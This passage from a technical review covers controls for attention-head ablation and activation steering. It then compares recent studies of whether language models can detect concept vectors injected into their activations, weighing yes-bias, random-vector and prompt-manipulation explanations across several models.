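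Huang picked the top five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half, so that heads that looked important by luck would not be counted as important. The test had two controls, each with 1,000 random sets of five heads. Sets drawn from any layer had an average effect of 0.029, and sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads averaged 0.051. No random set had as large an effect as the chosen heads (p = 0.001 for both comparisons). The layer-matched control matters because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where any damage can spread through the rest of the model.

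These controls show that the chosen heads matter more than others for copying, but not that they matter only for copying. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the right answer in arithmetic, by about two thirds as much. The difference between the two tasks was not clearly larger than it was for random heads (p = 0.078), and a larger repeat of the experiment gave weaker evidence (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the same test did find a task-specific effect. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the damage may come from setting the heads to an unnatural value rather than from the lost information.

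### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher claims that a vector makes a chat model admit when it does not know an answer, without making it more hesitant in general. The following protocol could test that claim.

1. **Define the outcome.** Write 200 questions about invented people, which the model cannot answer, and 200 easy questions that it normally answers correctly. For each question, measure the logit gap between "I don't know" and a definite answer. The effect is the average rise in this gap on the impossible questions minus the average rise on the easy ones. Before running the test, predict an effect of at least 1 logit.
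2. **Build the vector.** Use one set of questions to compute it, a second to choose the layer and strength, and keep the 400 test questions for the end. Leave sink tokens unsteered and report the vector's length relative to ordinary tokens at that layer.
3. **Build the controls.** Make 399 random-difference vectors, 399 shuffled-label vectors, and 20 vectors for unrelated concepts such as formality or sadness. Scale each one to the same KL divergence as the steering vector on neutral prompts, and record its norm and its cosine with the steering vector.
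4. **Check the method.** Run a vector with a known effect, such as switching to French, through the same steps with a suitable outcome.
5. **Run the test.** Apply the steering vector, its exact negative and all the controls to the test questions. Measure mathematics accuracy and attention to sink tokens in the same runs.

With 399 control vectors in a family, the smallest possible p-value is 1/400, or 0.0025. The 20 concept vectors are too few for a strict test, but they can reveal an obvious failure. The table gives some possible results and the conclusion to draw from each.

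| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The effect is 2.0, the reversed vector gives −1.6, and no control exceeds 0.7 | The result supports the claim |
| "I don't know" rises by 2.0 on both sets of questions | The vector causes general hesitation, so the claim is false |
| The effect is 2.0, but several unrelated concept vectors also reach 2.0 | The effect is not specific to this concept |
| Only shuffled vectors with cosines above 0.8 match the effect | The controls are near-copies and cannot settle the question |
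| The effect is 0.6, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.5 | The test is too imprecise to decide |

The researcher should write down in advance what result would refute the claim. Here, the claim fails if the French vector passed its own test and the whole 95% interval for the effect lies below 1 logit. A positive result would not show whether the vector works through a hidden pathway. Testing for that requires a separate check, such as the clamping test.

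## Do models detect an injected concept, or only a disturbance?

Researchers have used steering to test whether language models can report changes to their own activations. They add a concept vector to the residual stream, then ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. A "yes" could come from the concept, from the disturbance that any large edit causes, or from a vector that makes the word "yes" more likely. Studies with different controls support different explanations.

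### The injection experiment

Lindsey developed the experiment at Anthropic and ran it on Claude models (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average over other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Steering began just before the question and continued through the answer.

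A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, named the right concept, and said it detected an injection before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one.

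Two controls test the rival explanations. One injects a random vector of the same length as the concept vector, to see whether length alone triggers a report. The other injects the concept vector but uses a factual question whose answer is "no", to see whether the vector favours "yes" in general. The table shows the shift towards "yes" expected from each edit under each explanation, assuming the concept vector has an effect of 3 logits.

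| Explanation | Concept vector, injection question | Random vector, injection question | Concept vector, factual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept vector favours "yes" | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| The model senses any disturbance | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| The model senses disturbances in some directions only | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| The model reads the concept | +3 | 0 | 0 |

Both controls are needed, because a vector that biases the model towards "yes" passes the random-vector test, and a model that detects any disturbance passes the factual-question test. Even a model that passes both may only be detecting disturbances in certain directions, without identifying the concept.

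Lindsey ran both controls on Opus 4.1. Injecting concept vectors did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Random vectors produced no reports until they were as long as concept vectors at strength 8, when they produced reports in 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4. Size alone can therefore trigger some reports, but concept vectors trigger them at much smaller sizes. The 9% and the 20% are not directly comparable, because a random vector has no correct name, so the model only had to claim a detection in those trials.

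### Is it a bias towards "yes"?

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found such a bias in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added concept vectors to the tokens of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. Without an injection, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher than the logit for "YES". The strongest injection at the first layer moved this gap by 3.19 towards "YES". On factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the same injection moved the gap by 3.22 towards "YES".

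The two shifts matched at all 40 combinations of layer and strength, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.01 logits. Such close agreement is surprising even for a general bias, because a vector would normally affect different questions somewhat differently. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) cites a similar result by Godet, in which steering moved Mistral-22B towards "yes" about equally on the injection question and on questions such as whether 1+1=3.

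The choice of measure can also hide a bias. On the injection question, counting only the two possible answers, a gap of −3.96 gives "yes" a probability of 1.9%, and a shift of 3.19 raises this to 32%. Suppose the gap on a factual control question starts at −10. A shift of 3.22 would then raise the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.11%. Nearly equal shifts would therefore look like a 30-point effect on the injection question and almost no effect on the control.

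This matters for *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), which bases its case against a yes-bias on probabilities. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped steering before asking about the injection. One version of the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this prompt, the probability of "yes" averaged 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one, across nine concepts. On factual questions with clear answers, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, but a uniform push toward "yes" could also produce that pattern.

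Raising the probability of "yes" to the injection question from 0.8% to 39.9% takes a push of about 4.4 logits, which would also raise a 50% probability to 99%. On debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, "yes" had an average probability of about 50%, and injections moved it by at most 8.0 points. A uniform push toward "yes" is therefore unlikely to explain the main result. However, on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections moved the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, it moved more on these questions than on the injection question.

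The general bias toward "yes" that Hahami and colleagues found is not universal. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found little of it in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, where steering rarely changed a "no" to a "yes" on plain factual questions. They also measured the ratio of "yes" to "no" inside the models by applying the final normalization and output matrix to the activations of earlier layers. On the injection question, steering greatly raised this ratio in the middle layers, even when the model went on to answer "no". On the factual questions, steering mostly lowered it.

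But plain factual questions are an easy control. Lederman and Mahowald also wrote absurd questions in the same format as the injection prompt, in which half of the trials are supposedly real and half are controls. At one layer and strength, the steered Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Reports of an injected thought were more common than either at the layers Lederman and Mahowald compared.

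At many other layers, the steered model answered "yes" about as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. It had no information about the other model, so its answers about itself at those layers are not good evidence of detection. Steering can apparently make "yes" more likely on unusual questions like these without affecting answers to ordinary ones.

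### Asking where instead of whether

Hahami and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on a task where a uniform push towards "yes" would not help. They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). When two sentences received the same vector at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). The model could do both tasks only when the vector was injected in the early layers.

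The same model that showed only a yes-bias on one question clearly carried information about the injection on another. But the model could do this second task without identifying the concept. In a version with five sentences, injecting at layer 2 made every attention head in the next layer shift its attention most towards the correct sentence, so the model might just name the sentence that draws the most attention. Hahami and colleagues did not test random vectors, so their results cannot show whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

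Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added that control in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a vector at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and let the model answer with a position or "none". They scaled each vector to the token's norm and read the answer from the first output position, before the model could draw on text it had written. The table averages results over six ways of labelling the positions.

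| Model | Right position, with injection | "None", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

With random directions of the same length, accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing, so the size of an injection alone does not let these models locate it. The result is weaker evidence about whether they notice it, because "none" counts as a wrong answer. A model that always answered "none" would score 0%, while one that always detected a disturbance but guessed its position would score 10%.

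The comparison with random directions also favours concept vectors. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors and kept only the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately, but they did not select random directions in the same way. They tested the chosen concepts on new tokens, so luck is unlikely to explain the high scores. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama also falsely named a position in 87% of trials without an injection.

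### Does random noise rule out a disturbance?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of concepts and noise on the yes-or-no question. Averaged over 16 prompts, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points and random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.24. Both figures come from the same questions, so different starting probabilities cannot explain the gap. On one prompt, though, random vectors raised the probability by 10.9 points, compared with 45.1 for concept vectors, so the change from random vectors on the other 15 must average about −0.5 points.

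This rules out length alone as the cause in that model, but it doesn't rule out a disturbance, because a random vector can disturb a model much less than a concept vector of equal length. The negative of a concept vector is a stricter control. Subtracting the "bread" vector from an activation removes or reverses whatever the vector represents, and the result has no obvious meaning. Lindsey found that negative vectors at strength 4 produced reports about as effectively as concept vectors did. The words the model then named had no discernible pattern.

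Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, found more evidence of this kind in Gemma3-27B. They injected 500 concepts at one layer and strength, and the model almost never claimed an injection when there was none. The detection rate ranged from 0% for "monuments" to 97% for "trees". They called a concept detectable if the model reported it in at least 32% of trials, and 242 of the 500 met that threshold.

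This variation may arise partly because some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours "yes". That can't be the whole explanation, because a vector and its exact opposite can both produce reports. Macar and colleagues steered in both directions along the difference between two detectable concepts. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of such pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of the other concepts.

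They also swapped parts of the vectors. For detectable concepts, replacing the component along the direction that best separated the two groups' averages cut the detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%, and replacing everything except that component cut it to 44.4%. A single "yes" direction may therefore contribute, but other directions matter about as much.

The proposed mechanism responds to disturbances along many directions. Certain features in the later MLP blocks promote the answer "no" when nothing unusual happens and become less active when steering is strong, whether the vector is positive or negative. Restoring the most important of these features to their normal values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Many of the features are also active just before or during negative answers in ordinary text. Suppressing them might therefore favour "yes" on some other questions too, so the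 mechanism does not fully rule out a bias toward "yes".

Zou and colleagues likewise found that the direction of a change seems to affect detection more than its size. They compared concepts that the models located accurately with ones they located poorly, all at the same relative strength. In the attention heads that influence whether a model reports a position, the main change in the keys was 8% to 22% larger for the accurately located concepts. The queries' projection onto that change was 20% to 80% larger, which suggests that the queries lined up better with it.

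A model fine-tuned to detect injections can learn to ignore noise and still miss some meaningful vectors. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to report injections, and Gemma 2 9B then correctly rejected random vectors 94% of the time. Its training data included random vectors, so this result isn't evidence about untrained models. The model was also tested on vectors made by other methods and scaled to the same length. It detected 91% of those from one method, which had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the kind it was trained to detect, but only 1% of those from another, which had a similarity of 0.29.

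### Can the model name the concept?

If a model reads an injected concept, its wrong guesses should at least tend to be related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that they weren't when they injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B. Of the model's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen reported an injection 53.9% of the time at the best layer, but it correctly identified the concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. These percentages count only coherent answers.

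Correct names are hard to interpret too, because steering towards bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has recognized anything. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by ending the steering before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but at the later injection layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Correct names also appeared later in the answer than wrong guesses such as "apple". At one injection layer, the averages were about 43 words and about 12. Steering during the answer seems to produce many of the correct names.

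Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the steering before the question and asking the model to identify the concept by its number in a shuffled list. A push towards the word "truth" does not favour the number beside it. They read the answer from a layer near the end of the network because the signal weakened before the output. With nine equally likely concepts, a perfect answer would carry 3.17 bits of information about which one they had injected. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, and noise in the readout would give about zero.

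Information about the concept therefore survives in that model, but unevenly. With the prompt that raised "yes" to 39.9%, the information was 1.05 bits. Averaged over all nine concepts, the readout favoured "programming" 43% of the time, and it almost never identified cats or bread. Yes-or-no detection was no better than chance with the prompt that gave the most information about the concept. Detecting an injection and identifying the concept need separate tests, because a model can carry the concept without reporting an injection, and Qwen3-235B can report an injection without identifying the concept.

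### An injection or an unusual prompt?

A prompt can also put a model in an unusual state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. They did not inject anything into the activations in these trials. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections above chance, often reported injections in these trials too.

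In that version, the model could only answer that there was or was not an injected thought, so a wrong answer might reflect the lack of a better option. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer for manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and tended to choose the injection answer. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened, even in trials with a real injection.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be sensitive to something irregular. Their result is good evidence that a "yes" answer is not a specific sign of edited activations. It is weaker evidence that models can't identify the concept, because a model could recognize that a concept such as bread is unusually prominent without knowing whether the text or a researcher put it there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues make the similar point that a manipulated prompt also changes the activations.

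### Models, prompts or measures?

The table compares the studies that ran at least one of the two basic controls on models without special training for the task.

| Study | Models | Factual "no" questions | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | No more "yes" answers | Reports in 9% of trials, only at high strength |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Same logit shift as on the injection question | Not tested |
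| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Shift under 0.2 points | +0.24 points, against +21.1 for concepts |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B | Little change on most questions | Not tested |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B | Not needed, since the answer is a position | Position accuracy below 10% |

Only Lindsey and Pearson-Vogel's group used a yes-or-no question to test whether either a general preference for "yes" or the injected vector's length alone could explain the reports. Both found that neither was enough in the models they studied. Hahami and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the preference for "yes", but they used a different model, prompt and measure, so the disagreement can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

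The choice of measure matters, since a change of three logits can look large or negligible when converted to probabilities. But it can't explain everything, because Lederman and Mahowald compared ratios of "yes" to "no" within their models and found opposite shifts on the two kinds of question.

Results also vary between models, and chat training seems to be one reason. Before that training, Gemma3-27B reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one. Macar and colleagues found that OLMo-3.1-32B's reports began to differ between the two kinds of trial only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

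The prompt has at least as large an effect, which differs between models. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the text about how a model might access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%. In Llama-3.3-70B, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the same text lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model then said "yes" in 97% of trials without an injection.

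The same model can seem able to detect an injection in one study and unable to in another. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested the same model with a short prompt and measured 55% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 79% to 94% when they added any one of five longer texts, including one of meaningless filler. A failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model carries no information about the injection.
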